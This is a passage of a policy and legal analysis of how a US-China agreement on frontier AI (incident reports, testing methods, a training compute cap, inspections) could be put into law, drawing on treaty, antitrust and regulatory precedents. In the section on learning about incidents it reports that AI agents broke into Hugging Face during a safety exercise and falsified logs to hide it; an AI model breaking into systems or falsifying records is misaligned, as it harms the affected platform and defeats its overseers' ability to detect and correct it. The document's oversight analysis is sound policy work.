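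The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the treaty power to the national government and lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry treaties out. If the treaty was valid, he wrote, there could be "no dispute about the validity of the statute". A treaty can therefore sometimes allow Congress to pass a law that it otherwise could not.

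One worry is that a president and the Senate could use a treaty to give Congress power over anything. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, raised it after federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Her husband had fathered her closest friend's child, and Bond had gone to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. A judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison.

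In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly indicated that the chemical weapons law should reach "a purely local crime". Three justices would have limited the treaty power. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, an academic commentary, only two would have narrowed Congress's power to carry out a valid treaty. *Holland* therefore remains good law.

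An AI statute would have a second legal basis that was missing in Bond's case, Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The government had given up the argument that this power covered her prosecution, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that the question was not before the Court. A large training run uses chips and electricity bought on national markets to make a product sold across the country. Congress should cite the commerce power as well as the treaty, and state plainly that the cap covers a run carried out entirely within one state.

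### Executive agreements and state law

A president who makes an agreement without Congress may still be able to override state laws that interfere with it. In 1999 California required insurers operating there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, in order to help Holocaust survivors and heirs whose claims insurers had not paid. President Clinton preferred negotiation. In 2000 he and the German chancellor agreed on a compensation fund of 10 billion marks. His officials had already warned California that its law could derail the deal.

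The Supreme Court struck down the California law by five votes to four in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, held that valid executive agreements can override state law just as treaties can. The agreements with Germany, Austria and France had no clause overriding state laws, so the insurers had to show a conflict between the law and the president's policy. The Court found one because California took a harsher approach to insurers than the president had chosen.

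If an executive agreement with China let laboratories report incidents to Washington in confidence, but a state required them to publish the same reports, the companies would cite *Garamendi* against the state law. They might well lose, because the Court thought California had only a weak interest in old European insurance policies, whereas protecting residents from a local company's accidents is something states ordinarily do. In *Medellín*, the Court also said its decisions on settling international claims covered a narrow set of circumstances and were supported by a long practice, which AI agreements lack.

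Even if the companies won, the ruling would only remove a duty under state law. A president could use an executive agreement to free a laboratory from a state's rules but could not impose clause (c) in their place. Drafters who wanted to prevent this could specify that the agreement sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a problem much like the one in clause (d). Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in pesticides, inks and plastics, so a ban that left private factories alone would have been easy to evade. The negotiators therefore involved industry long before they had a final text. Trade associations advised delegations in Geneva, and in 1989 officials and company representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra. Governments also held trial inspections at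 working plants, which showed managers what inspectors would ask for and which trade secrets were at risk.

Industry also had a commercial reason to cooperate. Members of the Convention had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it after 28 April 2000, as the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain. American manufacturers would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out, and their trade association lobbied for ratification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar incentive for AI, under which only countries with approved domestic rules could import the most advanced chips.

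The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, but attached 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. Another required the government to get a warrant if an owner refused entry. For a routine inspection, it would need an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, it would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

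The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the state may not do. It has no force in US domestic law on its own, so Congress had to pass an implementing act, which it did in October 1998, eighteen months after the Convention entered into force. The act made it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, and let the government require companies to file declarations and give access to their plants. The Commerce Department then had to write detailed rules, and companies filed their first full declarations only in 2000, so for about three years the United States was failing to carry out part of a treaty it had ratified.

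Under the U.S. Code's *Warrants* (2012), officials must first ask the owner or operator for permission to inspect, and they need no warrant if they get it. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must give a judge an affidavit and whatever the international inspectors have disclosed about why they chose the site. The judge must promptly issue a warrant if the affidavit covers the required points. If a plant has its own facility agreement, the procedures in that agreement replace the standard ones in the U.S. Code. For a data centre, such an agreement could specify in advance which rooms inspectors enter and whether they see computer logs or only count chips.

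Congress also let the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that, in the words of the U.S. Code, "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The other parties did not agree to this. The Convention gives its members no general right to turn inspectors away, whereas the American nuclear protocol itself contains a national security exclusion. A refusal could therefore be legal under American law and still breach the Convention. Nobody knows how other members would react, since no member asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

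If Congress added the same power to refuse inspections to a law on clause (d), China would probably copy it. The two governments would do better to openly negotiate a right to refuse and attach a penalty to using it. For example, a government that closed a large site to inspectors might have to shut down some of its chips, or the other side might be free to suspend the cap.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

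A similar attempt for biological weapons failed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from relevant facilities and allowed visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk.

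People still disagree about how far industry was responsible. The American drug companies' association had lobbied against routine visits because a sample or a glimpse of a production process might reveal a valuable product. But the government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory as research for defence. Officials would probably have resisted the visits even if the companies had not objected. Still, chemical companies had spent years helping to design inspections they could accept, while drug companies had done much less.

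Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, whereas a dangerous culture fits in a flask and grows in ordinary equipment. Frontier AI resembles the chemical case as long as the cap is high, and Belfield thought international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies.

A low cap on training compute would affect many more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban clusters outside monitored facilities if they were more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would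 reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. Universities and small firms own clusters larger than this limit, so the law would have to cover many owners who have never thought arms control applied to them.

### Powers that governments already hold

Without new legislation, officials would have to enforce the four clauses with laws meant for other purposes. American export controls are probably the strongest of these. They cover both goods that leave the country and the release of controlled technology to foreigners inside it. According to the Asia Society, the Commerce Department used them in June 2026 to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards.

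The order shows that the government can restrict a commercial model without a vote in Congress. But it limited who could use the model, not how much compute Anthropic could use to train the next one. Export controls could deny American chips to a foreign company that broke the cap in clause (c), but would not stop an American company from breaking it at home. Export controls could also make clause (b) harder to carry out, since a laboratory might need a licence to share controlled testing software with China.

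The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, lets the president demand information from companies and inspect their premises for the act's purposes. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that relied on the act to require reports on training runs above 1e26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could reinstate the reporting requirement to learn whether an American laboratory was exceeding the cap. Using the act to forbid a run would be much bolder, because its main purpose is to secure production. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

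Trump's testing order of 2 June 2026 could support clause (b), but laboratories may decline to take part. The Asia Society reports that some people see even this voluntary review as the start of a licensing system.

American states have gone further in some respects. Since January 2026 California has required developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither state caps training. California may share its reports with the federal government but does not have to.

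The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 1e25 operations carry systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers, who must notify the European Commission, test the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers give the Commission strong control over sales in Europe, but they do not let it forbid a training run in Texas, or even in France, simply because of its size.

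In China, developers of large language models must pass a security assessment before they offer services to the public, and the internet regulator can withhold registration. The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for internal use without registering it. Chinese police can inspect data centres on site, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run informally, but if they did not, an American negotiator would have no published rule to cite.

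| Existing power | (a) Incidents | (b) Testing methods | (c) Training cap | (d) Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No general reporting duty | Can restrict sharing | Can deny chips abroad | Can check how foreign buyers use chips |
| Defense Production Act | Can demand some information | Can demand some test results | Can support reporting. A ban is doubtful. | American officials only, for the act's purposes |
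| Testing order of June 2026 | None | Voluntary access before release | None | None |
| California's law | Reports to the state | Published safety plans | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Reports to the Commission | Can evaluate models | Notice of large models, but no cap | Access to models, with no general right to enter data centres |
| Chinese rules | Reports of cyber incidents | Assessment before public release | No published cap | Chinese officials only |

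None of these powers gives a foreign inspector a right to enter a private data centre, and none sets a training cap. Clauses (c) and (d) need new law in all three jurisdictions.

### Learning about incidents

Even clause (a), the easiest of the four, depends on companies telling their governments what has happened. Paul Triolo put domestic reporting duties first for this reason. He also told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country could be one likely trigger for a notice, and suggested that dedicated technical staff handle the reports.

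In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. California's law would not clearly have required a report. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, which did not happen here, and deception of the developer that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, which is open to dispute in this case. A federal reporting duty should cover serious unauthorised access even if nobody is hurt.

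The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would therefore have produced a notice about a week after the attack ended. The law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to discover incidents in time, because a company cannot report an incident it has not detected.

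### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can sue to enforce it.

The accord could still help with clause (a), because an auditor inside a laboratory may hear of an incident that managers would rather not publicise. The accord does not cap training or give China a right to see audits. A company might break American law on deceptive business practices if it lied to customers about following the accord, but probably not if it openly announced it was leaving.

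At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge by releasing a model without promptly publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no authority was responsible for deciding who was right.

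Contracts are easier to enforce. A government could require every laboratory that sells it AI services to observe the cap and admit inspectors, and cancel the contract if the laboratory refused. A chip maker or cloud provider could put the same terms in its sales contracts. But a laboratory can turn down a government contract if complying would cost more than the contract brings in, and a supplier has little reason to penalize its best customer. China could not enforce either kind of contract unless the parties gave it that right, which an American company would be unlikely to do voluntarily.

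### Why laboratories cannot simply agree to slow down

If three laboratories agreed, without a government order, not to train any model with more than 3e26 operations for a year, they could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The act bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output harshly. Companies risk fines and claims for three times the damage to customers, and executives can go to prison.

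The laboratories would answer that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A lawyer could distinguish a temporary limit on a dangerous activity from an agreement about prices, but few executives would want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would accept the distinction.

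Some options carry less antitrust risk. Laboratories may jointly ask Congress for a cap, since petitioning the government is protected even if the cap would reduce competition. Each may decide on its own to pause, although a public offer to stop "if the others do" could look like an invitation to collude. Laboratories can usually cooperate on safety research and testing standards as long as they do not use this work to hide an agreement on release dates.

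The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, would not achieve the same purpose. An agreement to pause briefly after a serious AI incident might meet that test, but a long cap on commercial training would be harder to justify. Because these agreements are voluntary, companies could also leave them.

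European law is somewhat more flexible because it can allow a restriction whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. The manufacturers could show savings on electricity bills, but AI laboratories would find it much harder to measure the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

Chinese laboratories could face American antitrust claims too. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers for fixing prices, and the manufacturers replied that their government had required it. A jury awarded the buyers about $147 million, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law, after some 16 years of litigation. A public statute imposing the cap would avoid most of this dispute, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one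 another.

### Constitutional objections to inspections and a cap

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a laboratory could argue that it bars surprise visits by foreign inspectors. Warrants could solve most of this problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but that a judge may grant one based on a neutral inspection plan. The chemical weapons act follows this approach. A warrant for a surprise visit based on suspicion would require more evidence, and China might have to reveal intelligence sources to provide it.

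Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention also complained that foreign inspectors would exercise government power even though no one in the American government had appointed them. Congress can reduce this risk by having American officials obtain the warrants, escort the inspectors and control any use of force. The inspectors would then observe and report, but could not punish anyone.

Property rights raise a different objection. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as such property. If an inspector leaked a training method worth billions, the company would want the Treasury to pay. The chemical weapons act already allows some claims of this kind against the United States. Inspectors who counted chips and read electricity meters would learn fewer secrets than inspectors who read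 code, but this would mean relying on the weaker checks described earlier for military sites.

A laboratory could also claim that the cap itself took its property by making its chips less valuable. This claim is less convincing because the laboratory could still use the chips to run existing models or train smaller ones. Courts seldom order compensation when a general regulation leaves an owner with profitable uses.

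The free speech objection is harder to assess. Several American courts have treated computer code as speech, and a laboratory might argue that a training limit stops it from creating information. The government would answer that the cap limits the amount of computing, whatever the model is about, much as a fire code applies to a newspaper's building. That answer should work for clause (c) as written, but it would be much weaker for a law that dictated what models may output, or for the proposal by Scher and colleagues to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training. Congress could avoid that dispute by not restricting research, but better algorithms would then let laboratories train more capable models under the same cap.

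## What can regulators and AI safety institutes agree among themselves?

Government agencies often settle practical matters directly with their foreign counterparts. An agency-to-agency arrangement is a written understanding between two agencies about how each will do its own work, usually a memorandum that creates no legal obligations. In May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed one for their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, research new risks and perhaps exchange staff. The institutes need no new legal powers to do any of this.

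An agency's authority to make such an arrangement comes from the statute that created it or from the minister who oversees it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Neither has its own legal personality in international law, so a binding text that one of them signed with proper authority would bind the United Kingdom or the United States as a whole.

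An agency also cannot promise its partner the use of a power it lacks. In the 1980s the US Securities and Exchange Commission signed memoranda with foreign regulators on sharing evidence of insider trading, but it could compel witnesses only when it was investigating a possible breach of American law. If the conduct broke only the other country's law, the agency could only ask witnesses to cooperate voluntarily. In 1988 Congress let it use its subpoena power at a foreign regulator's request, even when no American law had been broken.

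### Two lawsuits over the European Commission's signature

The EU limits arrangements among regulators and AI safety institutes more strictly than most governments do. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, but it and the Council share power over external relations.

On 23 September 1991 the Commission's vice-president, Sir Leon Brittan, signed an agreement in Washington with the US attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The two sides would notify each other of competition cases that affected the other's interests, exchange information and coordinate enforcement. Either could ask the other to act against anticompetitive conduct on its territory. The agreement was about as modest as clauses (a) and (b). It required no change in the law, and either side could end it with 60 days' notice.

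France sued, arguing that only the Council could conclude international agreements. The Commission replied that this was an administrative agreement, and that failing to carry it out would lead only to its termination. In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Court of Justice found that the text was meant to have legal effects. Only the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had the legal personality to make such an agreement, so the Community was bound and could be liable if the Commission did not carry it out. The Commission also relied on its power to decide competition cases. The Court held that this internal power did not change who could conclude agreements with other countries, and it declared the Commission's act void.

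The Council and the Commission approved the agreement together in 1995, so the cooperation survived. For a similar agreement with Switzerland, the EU used the full procedure from the start. The *Council Decision of 21 October 2014* (2014) concluded that agreement with the European Parliament's consent, 17 months after signature.

The Commission might have hoped to avoid such delays by signing texts with no legal force. Switzerland had been contributing money to newer EU members in return for access to the enlarged EU market. In 2012 the Council asked the Commission to discuss a contribution for Croatia, which was about to join. The Commission and Switzerland settled on 45 million Swiss francs, and in November 2013 two commissioners signed a short addendum to an earlier memorandum. The Council, the Commission and Switzerland all agreed that the addendum was not binding, but the Council still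 sued the Commission, with the support of ten member states.

In *Council v Commission* (2016), the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding text with Switzerland. Deciding whether to sign even a non-binding text with another country means weighing the EU's interests, which is part of making its policy and therefore the Council's job. The Commission could not rely on the earlier instruction to negotiate, because nobody can know a text's final content when talks begin. The Court kept the effects of the Commission's decision in place until a new one replaced it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

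In an internal note, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council of the European Union's lawyers read this judgment broadly, concluding that the Council must also authorise the opening of talks. They said the rule applies even if the text names a single institution or service as the party. This is the winning side's interpretation, and the dispute was only about signature. Still, the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the Commission, would take a real risk if it signed a memorandum with CAISI on its own. Helping to write a technical paper on how to score a test would be safer than promising to tell the US government about incidents, because the paper probably commits the EU to no policy.

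### Bank capital and aircraft safety

Banking regulators have changed how banks operate without using a treaty. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after a West German bank collapsed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The committee now includes central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 its members agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. They applied the standard through their national rules, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

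The agreement worked largely because many members could already tell banks how much capital to hold. American regulators issued the new rules under existing statutes, so Congress did not have to vote on the Basel standard. The United States and Britain also had leverage over the other members, because they had announced a joint proposal in January 1987 that foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London.

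The committee has much less influence over a member that doesn't want to follow its standards. In December 2014 its reviewers rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but they could do little more than publish the finding. The members later agreed to apply the last part of their post-2008 reforms from January 2023, but the United States, the EU and Britain all missed the date. A common standard can also be poor. Several banks that met the Basel minimum still failed or needed rescue in 2008.

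China joined the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 2009, and reviewers rated its capital rules compliant in 2013. American and Chinese regulators can evidently work to the same non-binding standard when both have power over the companies concerned.

Aviation regulators rely on one another more heavily, under a binding treaty. Since 2011 an agreement between the United States and the EU has required the Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart to accept many of each other's findings on whether an aircraft design is safe. The governments agreed the principles, and the regulators write the detailed procedures. Manufacturers save money because they do not have to repeat every test. The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005, but their regulators did not complete broad procedures for accepting each other's approvals until 2017.

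Airlines cannot fly an aircraft without a certificate, so a regulator's acceptance of a foreign finding has immediate commercial value. The American and European regulators had also studied each other's methods for years. Each can still ground an aircraft the other has approved.

They needed that power after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The American regulator had certified the plane in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the Europeans had relied heavily on its judgement. In March 2019 China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. The European regulator then carried out its own review and kept the plane grounded until January 2021. An AI regulator that accepted foreign test results would need the same power to reconsider them, particularly if a laboratory had tested its own model.

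### What the AI institutes have agreed

CAISI and AISI have no model approvals to exchange, because neither American nor British law requires a laboratory to get their permission before releasing a model. In April 2024 ministers signed a memorandum under which the two institutes, then both called AI safety institutes, would run joint tests and explore staff exchanges. Later that year the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

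In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, but AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

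Access returned after 17 days, according to the opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The government did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

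A White House office asked private companies to hold back their models. The companies had no legal duty to provide them, so this could happen without any institute breaking a promise. A stronger memorandum between CAISI and AISI would not have helped, because CAISI could not have overruled the White House or ordered Anthropic to hand over the model.

In November 2024 bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not a founding member. The network's mission statement (2024) calls its members "technical organisations".

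After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By July 2026 they had met in Seoul and published guidance on testing, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

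The network resembles the Basel Committee, except that most of its founding members lack regulators' powers. The European Commission can order changes to a model, but most of the others are research and testing bodies that cannot. They can still make their work more consistent. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Sharing a tool may do more to standardise tests than signing a memorandum.

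Some institutes are also forming bilateral ties. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments plan to share information on frontier risks, cooperate on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations.

Belfield hopes the network could grow into an international AI agency. In his plan, the institutes would begin with joint evaluations, gradually move on to monitoring whether countries follow agreed safeguards, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. The institutes have started on joint evaluations, but they would need much stronger legal powers for monitoring and inspections.

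### China's CnAISDA

The most obvious Chinese partner for these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Asia Society describes it as a network of existing institutions, unlike CAISI, which is a government agency. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an institute at Tsinghua University and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

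If CAISI signed a memorandum with CnAISDA, it would be unclear who had promised what. The association may not be able to make its members share their methods, and it cannot speak for the internet regulator. A warning about an out-of-control American model might reach a professor before it reached anyone who could protect Chinese networks. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, so CAISI might need a licence to send it controlled software, although published open-source tools such as Inspect are generally exempt.

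This loose structure could still suit clause (b), because researchers can compare published methods without committing their governments to a policy. The Asia Society found that US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. It thinks the US-China talks could lead Beijing to concentrate testing in fewer CnAISDA members and give them more authority. In the meantime, Beijing could name the Shanghai AI Laboratory to handle test methods and the internet regulator to handle incidents.

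### Which clauses the agencies could carry out now

Clause (b) is the only one these bodies could largely carry out without new legislation. They can share their own methods and run the same tests on a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For example, CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each test the same DeepSeek model and find the reasons for any differences in their scores. For unreleased models, they would need the developer's consent.

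They could carry out part of clause (a) by sharing what they already know about incidents. But it is a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI would have to leave out some details or get the company's permission. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have agreed to protect it. CnAISDA is not such an authority, and CAISI may not qualify either. Governments would need clearer powers to get full reports from unwilling companies and to send them abroad.

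The institutes cannot impose the cap in clause (c). They could agree on how to count training compute and ask laboratories to report their totals voluntarily. Legislators would then have a tested definition to put into law. Belfield would similarly have national regulators require notice of large training runs and, in time, approve them in advance.

For clause (d), agencies could test ways of checking compliance during voluntary visits to data centres. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor can't see what it is computing. A trial would show how well the method works, but a company hiding a prohibited run would be unlikely to volunteer.

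## When do the limits take effect, and who may change or leave them?

Testing institutes can start exchanging methods as soon as they sign a memorandum, but the training cap in clause (c) and the inspections in clause (d) have to wait until a treaty enters into force. The limits may start without a country that has important laboratories if the conditions for entry into force are too easy to meet, or may never start if the conditions are too strict.

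### Counting ratifications or naming states

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after its 65th ratification, and the ratifications could come from any states. Hungary supplied the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the countries with the largest arsenals had joined. This put pressure on them, because a country still outside on that date would have no vote when the members set up the inspection agency. The United States and China ratified on 25 April. Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile, ratified only in November.

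To avoid starting without an important country, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, because nine of the 44 are not among them. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, in the American case because the Senate voted against it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

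The treaty's monitoring stations operate even though it has not taken effect, and they detected all six North Korean tests. But no country can demand an on-site inspection until it does. An AI agreement in the same position might still produce incident notices, but not the inspections promised in clause (d).

A treaty between two countries usually takes effect when they exchange instruments of ratification, the formal documents confirming their consent. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for the INF Treaty in June 1988, less than six months after signing it. Their 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons did not take effect until 1990, partly because the United States wanted better verification.

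The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a useful compromise for a larger group. To take effect, it needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, both named in the text, and by enough other countries to bring the total to, say, 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. No small country could then block the treaty alone.

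The two most detailed proposals for limiting AI include little on how the limits would take effect. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a 15-article agreement with no article on ratification or entry into force. Their draft does give states a strong reason to join, since members could not sell AI chips to non-members without special permission. In the other proposal, Finke assumes that China and all 32 NATO countries sign. If all 33 had to ratify before the cap took effect, any one of them could delay it.

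### Starting before ratification

Governments can apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for approval at home, and doing so creates legal duties. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

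Even inspections can begin before a treaty takes effect for a country. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and promised to apply it provisionally for the month before it took effect there. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before that date. However, Syria was under threat of American air strikes, and the inspectors went to sites that its government controlled.

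Provisional application does not give a government new powers over companies. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and governments promised to follow much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed. Under existing law, an American president could exchange lists of government data centres as soon as the agreement was signed, but could not impose clause (c) on a laboratory before Congress acted. Section 2573 would probably also stop the president from provisionally accepting a cap on military training runs.

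A delay between signature and entry into force also gives laboratories a reason to hurry. A company that expects a cap in six months may start its largest run now, so the agreement should specify whether runs in progress can finish. It should also cover further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues would limit such training to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of their limit for a new model. They counted 50 to 100 models whose training had already exceeded the new-model limit by mid-2025.

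### Why a compute cap goes out of date

Better training methods weaken the cap during the talks and continue to weaken it once it is in force. Suppose a model needs *C* operations to train today, and laboratories become *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, a laboratory can train an equally capable model with *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>26</sup>/3<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years.

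The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use is an average over years of progress in language models. It goes back to work by Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was roughly 5 to 14 months, and where the true figure falls in it greatly affects how long a treaty limit lasts.

| Assumed rate of improvement | Operations needed after two years | After five years |
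|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months (about 1.8-fold a year) | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Halves every 5 months (about 5.3-fold a year) | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

*Each row starts with a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations.*

After five years the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 200. The uncertainty may be greater, because the estimate is based on how well models predict text and leaves out much of the later training that makes them good at reasoning or using software. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*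 (2025), Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments that reproduced only a small part of the estimated gains, and concluded that much of the improvement appears only in large training runs.

A cap would itself change the rate, but the direction is hard to predict. Laboratories would have fewer large runs in which to test new methods, but a stronger reason to look for methods that save compute. Negotiators should therefore include a way to change the cap rather than build a long-term treaty around one forecast.

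### How treaty members update their limits

Members of the Montreal Protocol can use an "adjustment" to tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

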